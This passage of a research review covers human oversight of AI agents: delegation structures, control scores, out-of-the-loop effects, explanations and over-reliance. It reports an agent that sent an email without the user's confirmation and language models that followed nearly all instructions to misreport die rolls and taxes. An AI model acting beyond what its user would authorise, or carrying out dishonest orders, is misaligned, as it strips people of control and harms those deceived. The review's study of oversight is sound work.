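Chiatti and colleagues are cautious about the cause of the increase, because participants may have learned the task, grown more comfortable with the AI or become tired, and the experiment can't distinguish between these. The first group also saw the videos in a fixed order, though the increase remained about the same when the researchers adjusted for differences between videos. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.45, so the true increase could be almost nothing. If the increase is real, it would fit the growing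 use of automatic approval among people who work with coding agents.

The participants only said what they would do. They did not face the consequences of any answer they delegated, and choosing to verify took none of their time. In real work, some of those who said they would verify might not do so.

#### Regretting an action that went well

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had twenty computer science students use OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages, for five tasks. The agent took real actions, but in a test environment with made-up files. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent had been, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

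| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students were happy to let the agent handle everything except the email, which it sent without showing them a draft. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation when asked what was most confusing or risky about this task. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the person regrets that the agent acted beyond what they would have authorised, not how well it did the job. This resembles the difference between capacity trust and moral trust, since someone can think an agent capable and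 still doubt that it will respect their wishes.

The students' task was to have the email sent, so it is debatable whether the agent exceeded its instructions. One student admitted asking it to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". This makes sense if the student, who gave the order before the email was written, wanted to decide again after reading it. For the internships, the agent only made a recommendation, so the students could always judge it before anything happened.

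Pochampally and colleagues think people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than whenever the stakes are high. A student could have lost marks if the agent chose the wrong file for a course, yet few students wanted it to ask first. But the agent only identified the file and didn't submit it, so students could still check its choice. The researchers acknowledge that the file and email tasks differed in several ways at once and that their design can't show which difference mattered. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so students may have trusted the agent less partly because they thought it did worse on that task. An experiment could settle this by having the agent write equally good messages and letting students take back only some of them after sending.

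### Blaming the wrong adviser

People need to know which of an agent's decisions led to a bad result before they can adjust how much they rely on it. This is hard when several agents contribute and the result comes late. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval game in which 26 people each played six rounds. Each player had five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack the enemy's. Every minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, another recommended how many to use for attack, and the player decided. Each round lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a final score.

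Players did best when they launched their defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks made less difference. After a bad round, however, players often kept their defence much as it was and launched their attacks later. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged what had gone wrong and blamed the wrong adviser. If so, they would have come to rely too little on the attack adviser and too much on the defence adviser, whose advice was hurting their results.

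We can't tell from the players' behaviour whether they blamed anyone. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so a player who thought the defence was too weak might hold back an attack to keep some aircraft in reserve, as the researchers suggest. After each round, the researchers asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had given bad advice. The answers would help to decide between these explanations, but the researchers did not analyse them.

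The main analysis of attack timing also left out rounds in which players changed their overall defence. Players who had defended the way the adviser recommended often changed their strategy after a bad round, though not always for the better. The feedback was only partly delayed, because a running score was on the screen throughout. The strategy treated as best was the one that had worked best in these games, so there may have been better ones. The experiment shows that people can change the less important part of their strategy after a failure, but it is weaker evidence about which agent they hold responsible.

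### Over-reliance and under-reliance in each structure

The delegation structure determines what a person has to do, or fail to do, to rely on an agent too much or too little:

| Structure | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Following a wrong recommendation | Rejecting a right one |
| Approval | Consenting to a wrong action | Refusing or spoiling a right one |
| Case division | Leaving a case with the agent that it gets wrong | Keeping or taking back a case that the agent would get right |
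| Supervised autonomy | Letting a wrong decision stand | Reversing a right one |

Someone who supervises an autonomous agent but cannot override it can do neither of these things, because whoever gave the agent the job has already decided how far to rely on it.

When people can choose whether to rely on an AI, no division of work consistently leads them to rely on it too much or too little. When they had to choose without first seeing the AI's output, people in Fügener and colleagues' experiments delegated too few images to a more accurate AI, while the trivia teams left their AIs on for longer than was ideal. When they could see the output first, the trivia players rarely accepted a wrong answer, but most people accepted the flawed currency plan. The trivia answers were probably easier to check, since a player may recognise the right answer on hearing it, but people can't reliably tell whether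 a plan will work by reading it.

Some mistakes don't show up in any single answer. This may be why participants given biased advice in van der Stigchel and colleagues' triage experiment, which compared them with participants given sound advice, did not correct for the bias. Because the study was exploratory, it can't establish how common this is, but there is good reason to expect it. Suppose an AI agent recommends sending older patients home slightly more often than their symptoms justify. Each recommendation can look defensible because the patient's record usually contains something to support it. The bias appears only when someone compares many patients, which a doctor who reviews one case at a time may never do. To catch it, the hospital would also have to check the agent's past recommendations as a group and tell the doctor the result before her next shift.

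## How much control the person keeps

A doctor who finds out that an agent sends too many older patients home needs the power to reverse its decisions. To stop it, she also has to see and understand a decision before it takes effect, and then actually reverse it.

Suppose an agent places 100 patients in a shift and the doctor would want to change 20 of the placements. She may reverse any of the 100 but has time to review only 40, chosen at random, which will include about eight of the 20. If she reverses five of those eight, she has corrected a quarter of the placements she would have wanted to change. The hospital could report her control as 100%, 40% or 25%, depending on whether it measures the share of placements she may reverse, the share she reviews, or the share of unwanted placements she corrects.

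How to give people more control depends on what keeps them from having it. A slower agent, for example, doesn't help a doctor who trusts it too much to check its work. In their firefighting experiment, Verhagen and colleagues let people override the agent, which the autonomous triage agent didn't allow, and recorded how often they did so.

### A robot that hands over sensitive decisions

In this experiment, a simulated robot searches a burning building for victims while a person supervises it from a screen. The building has 14 offices and can burn for 150 simulated minutes, or 15 real minutes, before it collapses. The team has to decide whether to search for victims or contain the fire, and whether to put out a fire or evacuate a mildly injured victim first. It also has to decide whether to send in firefighters, either to find the source of the fire or to rescue someone critically injured.

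Before each decision, the robot predicts its moral sensitivity, from zero to six. Rotterdam firefighters named the facts that matter, 54 people rated the sensitivity of situations described to them, and the researchers fitted a linear formula to the ratings for each kind of decision. For a rescue, the formula starts at 6.47 and subtracts

- 0.050 for each minute before the building collapses
- 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety threshold
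- 0.48 if the victim is near the source of the fire

If the building can stand for another 45 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is near the source, the prediction is

6.47 − (0.050 × 45) − 0.48 = 3.74

Each of the 72 participants worked with two robots that differed only in when they handed over a decision. The less autonomous robot did so when the predicted sensitivity was above 3.5, and the more autonomous one when it was above 5.0. At a predicted sensitivity of 3.74, the first robot would leave the rescue decision to the person, and the second would make it itself. The second would hand it over only once the building had less than 20 minutes left. Participants could take over any decision a robot kept, or give back one it had handed over.

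The thresholds are based on the same survey, which also asked people how comfortable they would be with a robot making the decision. On average, people became uncomfortable at a sensitivity of 4.2, so Verhagen and colleagues chose one threshold below that point and one above it.

The formulas predict how morally loaded people find a decision, not how likely the robot is to get it wrong. When the team must decide whether to continue the search and knows there are several victims, the formula gives at least 5.02, and both robots hand the decision to the person. When nobody knows how many victims there are, it gives at most 4.80, so the more autonomous robot makes the decision itself. The person then loses the decision because the team has less information, even though a second opinion may help most in that situation.

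#### What participants noticed and preferred

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions given to the person | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Moral trust (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Capacity trust (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Control score | 50.58% | 46.90% |

One robot let people make almost four times as many decisions as the other, but only 38 of the 72 participants (53%) noticed a difference between the two. People who don't notice that a robot is making four out of five decisions are unlikely to question whether it should make that many.

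Participants had significantly more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, by 0.37 points. Their capacity trust in it was also 0.27 points higher, but that difference was not significant. The two gaps are similar in size, so participants may have trusted the less autonomous robot slightly more in both respects.

Of the 38 people who noticed a difference between the robots, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people would rather be involved than have a more autonomous agent. But the 22 were fewer than a third of all participants, and almost half of all participants never noticed that one robot involved them more. The logs are better evidence for the conclusion, because participants overrode a larger share of the more autonomous robot's allocations.

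#### Why people seldom stepped in

Verhagen and colleagues count any decision the robot keeps at a sensitivity of 4.2 or more as one the participant should take back. Only the more autonomous robot kept such decisions. Participants took back 26.99% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 29.70 percentage points. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, some participants must have stepped in often and others hardly at all.

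In interviews with 22 participants, those who left decisions with the robot mostly said that they trusted it and found it competent, predictable and ethical. Trust seems to be a simpler explanation for their choice than the researchers' suggestion that participants struggled to act on their responsibility. They had some reason to trust the robots, because the robots followed firefighting guidelines and most participants rescued every victim, with no significant difference between the robots.

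The standard of 4.2 is also debatable, since it only marks where the average survey respondent became uncomfortable. A participant who was happy for the robot to decide at 4.5 did nothing wrong by letting it. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that people neglected their duty, but it does show that people with full power to intervene may rarely use it when the agent seems to be doing well. Researchers would have to make the robot sometimes decide badly to find out whether people would step in when it mattered.

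#### The effect of showing consequences

Verhagen and colleagues also divided the participants into three groups that received different explanations. All three saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing else, the second also got feature explanations, and the third got consequence explanations.

People who saw explanations of consequences took back more decisions than people who saw feature explanations or no explanations. With the more autonomous robot, they did so increasingly often once a decision's sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other groups' rates stayed flat. Consequence explanations therefore seem to have led people to intervene in the decisions others had rated most serious. In the interviews, five people in this group gave control or responsibility as a reason for taking a decision back, compared with four who had seen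 feature explanations and none who had seen no explanations. One of the five said that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

The association between explanation type and behaviour was small, at 0.086 on a scale from zero to one (Cramér's V). The test treats every decision as independent, though each participant made many, so the result is less certain than its p-value of under 0.0001 implies. It is also unclear what people responded to. Reading that falling iron may block the exit helps someone weigh the options, but it also reminds them that lives are at risk. A group that saw only a warning that the decision was serious would have helped to separate these effects.

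Neither trust nor the control score differed significantly between the three groups. People can intervene more without scoring higher on control because of how the researchers calculated the score.

### A control score that depends on its lowest part

Before the experiment, the same researchers asked a focus group of five experts how to measure meaningful human control. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) reports that the discussion supported measuring traceability with tests of people's awareness of the situation. The discussion also suggested that good outcomes are not enough to establish control, because one has to know the reasons behind them.

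The score in the firefighting experiment has five components, each converted to a scale from zero to one. The last column gives invented results for one participant.

| Component | How the researchers measured it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exercise of control | Seven ratings, for example of time pressure and overview | 0.70 |
| Involvement | Quiz about the fire and the victims | 0.75 |
| Understanding of the robot | Quiz about what the robot did and would do | 0.50 |
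| Interaction | Share of logged decisions in which she intervened or held back correctly | 0.90 |
| Understanding of responsibility | Two ratings of how responsible she and the robot were | 0.65 |

The five scores average 0.70, but the control score is the lowest of them, 0.50. Using the minimum makes sense because a person who understands a robot perfectly but never corrects it has little control over it, and an average would let her understanding make up for her inaction. But the minimum doesn't reflect improvements in the higher scores. If this participant handled every decision correctly, her interaction score would rise from 0.90 to 1, but her control score would stay at 0.50.

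Showing consequences could change behaviour without changing the score because interaction with the robot was the lowest component in only about 10% of cases. Taking back the right decisions therefore rarely raised anyone's score. Understanding of the robot was the lowest component in 39.46% of cases.

That component is a weak basis for measuring control. It comes from eight multiple-choice questions per task, about half of which ask which victim the robot found where. Someone can forget that the robot found an older woman in office 10 and still know when it will hand over a decision. One more correct answer would raise the example participant's score by 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the difference between the two robots.

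The scoring of interaction also favours the less autonomous robot. That robot hands over every decision above 3.5, so it never keeps one above 4.2, the threshold for the person to take a decision back. A participant who never intervenes therefore gets full marks for interaction with this robot but loses marks with the other. Interaction was the lowest component in 18.92% of scores with the more autonomous robot and 1.37% with the less autonomous one. This scoring rule explains some of the difference in control, but it also reflects a real difference in how much each robot requires of its supervisor.

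The component that includes time pressure and overview was the lowest more often with the less autonomous robot (26.03% of scores) than with the more autonomous one (12.16%). Having more decisions to make seems to have left some people feeling less able to make them well. The difference between the scores of 50.58% and 46.90% is too small to settle how autonomous such a robot should be, and neither score means that people controlled about half of what the robot did.

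### Losing readiness while watching

A supervisor may have the power and the time to step in but no longer know enough about the situation to take over. If a triage agent fails at the sixtieth patient, the doctor has to work out which beds are free, who is getting worse and what the agent was about to do. A doctor who placed the first 59 patients herself would already know most of this.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions using rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How badly they lost track depended on how much control they had while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost track because they went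 from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports a simulated flight experiment. In one condition, the computer found and identified targets but the pilot decided when to fire. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the decision to fire.

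*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) describes a wider pattern called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. According to this account, a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but worsens performance when it fails. The same group tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

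For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the arrangements by how much they automated and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means every increase in automation improved performance, and −1 means every increase made it worse. The average was +0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when people had to take over after a failure. People also tended to be less aware of the situation when more was automated (−0.29). These correlations show how consistent the pattern is but give little indication of its size, because a slight improvement counts as much as a large one if both are statistically significant.

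The trade-off looked much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlation after a failure was −0.90, but this figure seems to come from only two of the six, since the other four have no result for performance after a failure. The finding is now often used to argue that the person should make the decision and the machine should only inform her. It is reasonable to expect that someone who chooses actions herself stays better prepared to continue alone, but two experiments can't establish how much better.

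#### Contrary findings from a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that students did short laboratory tasks in most of the 18 experiments. Only four used other participants, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and military personnel. Three of these measured awareness of the situation, and none found that it changed with the degree of automation.

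Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, described more fully in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Crews worked in a full simulation of a control room with a computer system that helped them carry out procedures and had one manual and three automated modes. More automation had no significant effect on the crews' performance, and they scored higher on awareness of the situation.

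Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a real test because the computer system never failed. The fault was in the plant, where a valve failed to close, and the system was there to help the operators deal with such faults. A system that keeps working should help in an emergency, so the result doesn't show what happens when the system breaks down. This objection seems right to me, but only for the claim about failures. The criticism that most of the 18 experiments relied on students still stands.

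The measure of awareness is also questionable because it tested whether operators knew which readings were important. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which fits the older pattern. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real drop in performance.

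It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to experts, and there is even less evidence about current AI agents. Zhou and colleagues planted errors for people to catch, but the agent then redid the work, so nobody had to finish the job alone. The closest recent research is on cars that steer and brake while the driver watches. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Mental workload changed in some studies but not in others.

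A direct test with an AI agent would be simple to run. Some people could approve each of the agent's steps while others only watch. The agent could then stop without warning halfway through the task, and researchers could measure how long people take to continue and how many mistakes they make. The experiment should also include people who work alone throughout, because any job is hard to pick up in the middle.

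### Control through instructions

A person who can't keep up with an agent can still control it by giving it instructions beforehand. The health professionals in the triage experiment felt that stating their values gave them little control, but instructions can have a large effect on what an agent does. The form of the instructions also affects what people ask for.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that rewards lying. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

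In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The last group set a goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

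| How people reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Gave the program rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal | About 15% |

A second study with 801 people let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results among them were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing that she is asking for one, but if she turns a dial towards profit, she leaves the lying to the program. In this experiment, the person chose how much to gain by setting a target total on the dial, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until the reports added up to it.

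The categories make the comparison somewhat uneven. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who moved it one step from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead. Some participants may have treated "maximize profit" as an ordinary instruction in a game for small sums, without thinking about what it would require. That would make them less dishonest, but it would also give them less control, since they didn't realise what they had asked for.

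People who give an agent goals may keep less control than they hope. Rules make a person spell out what she wants, but they fail in situations she didn't foresee, such as a drone encountering a funeral procession. A goal covers unforeseen situations because the agent works out the details, but it may then do things she would not have ordered or would prefer not to know about. In terms of meaningful human control, an agent can track her wish for profit very well while she understands little of how it pursues that profit.

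#### When the agent doesn't refuse

Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote instructions for the die-roll task, and by their own account about 25% asked for some cheating, close to the figure for rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a human. In a similar task about reporting income for tax, the difference was significant but small. People wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average, and humans 85.0%.

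Humans and machines differed much more in how they responded to instructions to cheat. Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of these instructions and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In the tax task, the models' compliance was around 60%, with all four complying more than half the time.

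Adding a warning to the instructions reduced cheating, especially when the warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well, and three of the four models still mostly cheated. These models are several generations old, so the rates may be quite different now. When a human assistant refuses a bad order, the person who gave it has a chance to reconsider. If an agent carries out whatever it is told, nobody questions the order after it is given.

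### Measuring the person's share of responsibility

A person can be formally in charge of a decision and still have little influence on it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much of the outcome comes from her:

person's share = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is one bit when two outcomes are equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the outcome that someone would still have after learning everything the automation observed, concluded and chose. If the automation's output always predicts the outcome, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is zero.

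For a choice between two outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Suppose an agent recommends admitting half of all patients and sending the other half home, and a doctor makes the final decision. If she overrides one recommendation in ten, equally often in both directions, the uncertainty about her decision once the recommendation is known is the entropy for p = 0.1, or 0.47 bits. Half of the patients are still admitted, so the entropy of the outcome is one bit and her share of it is 47%.

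| Recommendations she goes against | Her share |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |

The formula measures how much the person changes the outcome, not whether she does so carefully or well, as the first and last rows show. A doctor who examines every patient and agrees with the agent each time has a share of zero, the same as one who never looks. A doctor who ignores the agent and tosses a coin has a share of 100%.

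Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless, with a human operator who makes the final decision. They compare the operator and the machine by sensitivity, which is how well each can tell targets from harmless objects. They assume the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has some information the machine lacks. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share falls below 20%, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, her share is close to zero. A rational operator defers to a much better machine, so her authority to overrule it makes little difference to the outcome.

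Douer and Meyer warn that keeping people in the loop when they have little real influence can expose them to unjustified legal liability and self-blame. Others call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In this model, the operator's share is the same whether she has to approve each attack or can only veto it, because she sees the same information and makes the same choice in both cases. This holds only because the model ignores time. If she has 30 seconds to object and needs 45 to examine the target, a veto gives her no influence, whereas a system that needed her approval would have to wait. The model also assumes that she always acts on her own judgement, but people in the firefighting experiment may well have failed to do so.

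The operator's share can be higher if she and the machine's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as she is. Her share is under 10% when she and the designers weigh mistakes the same way, but rises to between 40% and 50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten. She then has good reason to overrule the machine, because it is accurate but set to priorities she doesn't share.

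The same would be true of a doctor whose agent predicts survival better than she does but gives too little weight to something she cares about. If the agent asked for her values before the shift and applied them, she would have less reason to overrule it. Her calculated share would then fall, even though the agent's decisions would reflect her values more closely. The formula counts only what she does after the agent makes its recommendation, so it misses any control she exercised in advance.

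## When people use the agent's explanations

A person can read an agent's reasons before overruling it, but this takes time and may tell her nothing she needs. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this time against what they expect to gain. They can accept the agent's answer, use the explanation to check it, or work out the answer themselves. On this account, the triage professionals who left explanations unread may have chosen sensibly.

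### When reading an explanation pays

Vasconcelos and colleagues give their account in words, but it can also take the form of an inequality. Checking an answer with the help of its explanation is worth the trouble when

chance that the agent is wrong × chance that checking corrects the error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose an agent places one patient in ten wrongly, and a doctor considers a wrong placement as bad as losing 300 seconds of her time. Reading the agent's explanation takes her 10 seconds and lets her correct half of the errors. Compared with accepting every placement without reading the explanation, reading it gains her 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 5 seconds per patient. Assessing each patient herself would correct 90% of the errors but take 40 seconds, so she would lose 13 seconds per patient compared with accepting every placement.

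| | Gain from reading | Gain from assessing the patient herself | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figures as above | +5 | −13 | Read |
| Explanation takes 20 seconds to read | −5 | −13 | Accept |
| Agent is wrong in 3% of cases | −5.5 | −31.9 | Accept |
| An error costs 900 seconds | +35 | +41 | Assess |

The last row shows that higher stakes don't always make the explanation the better choice. If errors are bad enough, a check that catches only half of them is too weak, and the doctor should do the work herself.

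The third row is a problem for anyone who wants people to supervise good agents, because a person gains less from each check when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that finds the same problem for employers, who may have to spend more to motivate people to check AI as it gets more reliable.

People act on their own estimates of these quantities. A doctor who thinks the agent is wrong in 3% of cases will stop reading its explanations, even if the true figure is 10%.

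#### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and 50 columns, but not noticeably in small and medium ones. Checking whether a route crosses a wall takes far less effort than solving a maze that large, but it saves little effort in a small maze. When the researchers gave the route in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation.

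People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another experiment, people chose between solving a maze for full pay and solving it with more help for less pay. They gave up more pay for highlighted routes than for written ones.

The clearest result came from a version that coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. But software that can mark exactly where an answer goes wrong could also correct it, so this design has little use outside an experiment.

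All the explanations in these experiments were accurate, and every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. A chart of the features behind a prediction or a paragraph of plausible reasons contains no such proof. The maze experiments show that people use explanations that make answers easy to check, but few explanations of real decisions make checking easy.

### What the person wants to know in each role

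The delegation structure affects both sides of the inequality, because it determines what the person has already worked out, what she can still change and how much time she has.

| Structure | What the agent explains | The person's question | Time to read | When reading pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Its recommendation | Why this option and not mine? | Part of the time she has for the case | Mostly when they disagree |
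| Approval | The action it proposes | What will happen if I agree? | As long as she likes, but the agent waits | When the action is hard to undo |
| Case division | Why a case went to her or to the agent | Should I move this case? | Time taken from her own cases | When she might change the split |
| Supervised autonomy | What it has done | Should I stop it or change its instructions? | Until its next action, or any time afterwards | When she can still change something |

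When the agent gives advice and already agrees with the person, its reasons will rarely change her mind. When her role is to approve the agent's work, she may not have considered the case at all, so an explanation could save her a lot of effort. A bad explanation is also most likely to mislead her in this role, because she has no answer of her own to compare it with.

If a supervisor cannot override the agent, reading its explanations only helps her give better instructions next time. The inequality then predicts that she will read very little. But most of the triage professionals read some of the autonomous agent's explanations, several of them out of curiosity, a motive the account leaves out.

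#### Explanations for a person who allocates cases

A person who hands over cases without seeing the agent's answers can't use explanations of those answers, but an explanation of how the agent generally works may help her decide what to hand over.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German estate agents. Each had to predict the listing prices of four apartments and could hand any of them to an AI without seeing its prediction. Beforehand, half the estate agents saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions on average.

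| | Without charts | With charts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of predictions they expected to get right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Share they got right (within 10% of the price) | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Apartments handed to the AI | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, AI and estate agent together | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The charts made the estate agents less overconfident, but not significantly better at predicting prices. They also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the AI was. The researchers conclude that people noticed that the AI's logic differed from their own and began to doubt themselves. In a second experiment, 200 finance workers predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. The charts again reduced overconfidence, and accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66%.

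Handing over more apartments explains only part of the improvement in the first experiment. If the group without charts had delegated 54% of apartments, with the same average errors on those it kept and those it delegated, its overall error would still have been about €290,000. The rest of the improvement seems to come from better choices about which apartments to keep. This is supported by the finding that the charts made no difference to the estate agents' errors on the apartments they kept when they had to decide whether to delegate before seeing an apartment's details. But errors in euros give a few expensive apartments a lot of weight, and each person had only four apartments in total.

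The AI alone would have had an average error of €113,524, so the estate agents would have done better to hand over every case. Anything that lowers people's confidence is likely to help when the AI is so much better than they are. With a worse AI, the same charts could make people hand over cases they should keep.

### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can also make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a competition on health equity. They worked either without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with both that recommendation and GPT-4's reasons for it.

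Evaluators who had the AI's help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry. Adding reasons made no significant difference when the AI recommended rejection on factual grounds. When the recommendation was a matter of judgement, evaluators who saw the AI's reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

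This fits the inequality, because an evaluator can check a factual claim against the entry but has to form her own judgement to check one. GPT-4's reasons also don't describe how it reached its recommendation. It generates both as text likely to follow what came before, so good reasons are weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

Evaluators who clicked more while considering a factual rejection were more likely to overrule it, especially when they were shown written reasons for it. Lane and colleagues interpret the extra clicking as closer scrutiny. It may be, but people who already doubt a recommendation also have more reason to click.

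#### Did the reasons make decisions worse?

Accounts of this experiment differ on how much harm the AI's reasons did. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analyse 3,002 decisions and report that evaluators did better with the AI than without it, whether or not it gave reasons. Reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve the quality of their decisions. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports that a 2026 paper by the same group found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. With reasons, evaluators rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts would have passed.

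*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) concludes that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold reasons altogether. One experiment whose main result changed between papers is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The panel's verdict is also only an opinion about which ideas deserved another look, and doesn't show which would have worked. And applicants who want to contest a rejection need to know the reasons for it, even if those reasons don't help the evaluator.

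A laboratory experiment that didn't involve experts found much the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either someone's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

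People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction, but explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, and the participants who saw them took the longest to answer. Accuracy hardly differed between the groups.

The explanations took more time than the measurements include, because they appeared word by word and timing started only when the last word was on the screen. At the average speed, 100 words would have taken about six seconds to appear. The explanations did not make people better at the task.

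#### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to find out why explanations can backfire. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars cost more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. About half also saw a feature explanation. The researchers had altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time.

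On average, participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.0 of the 12 cases and corrected a wrong answer in 0.6. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent they found the AI and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. The researchers then estimated how these ratings were related to the number of right answers people gave up:

| Path from perceived transparency to right answers given up | Estimate |
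| --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people reject wrong advice, but also makes them trust the AI and feel less responsible, and that these two effects outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomised only who saw an explanation. The rest of their evidence is correlations between ratings and behaviour, and people who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify their choice.

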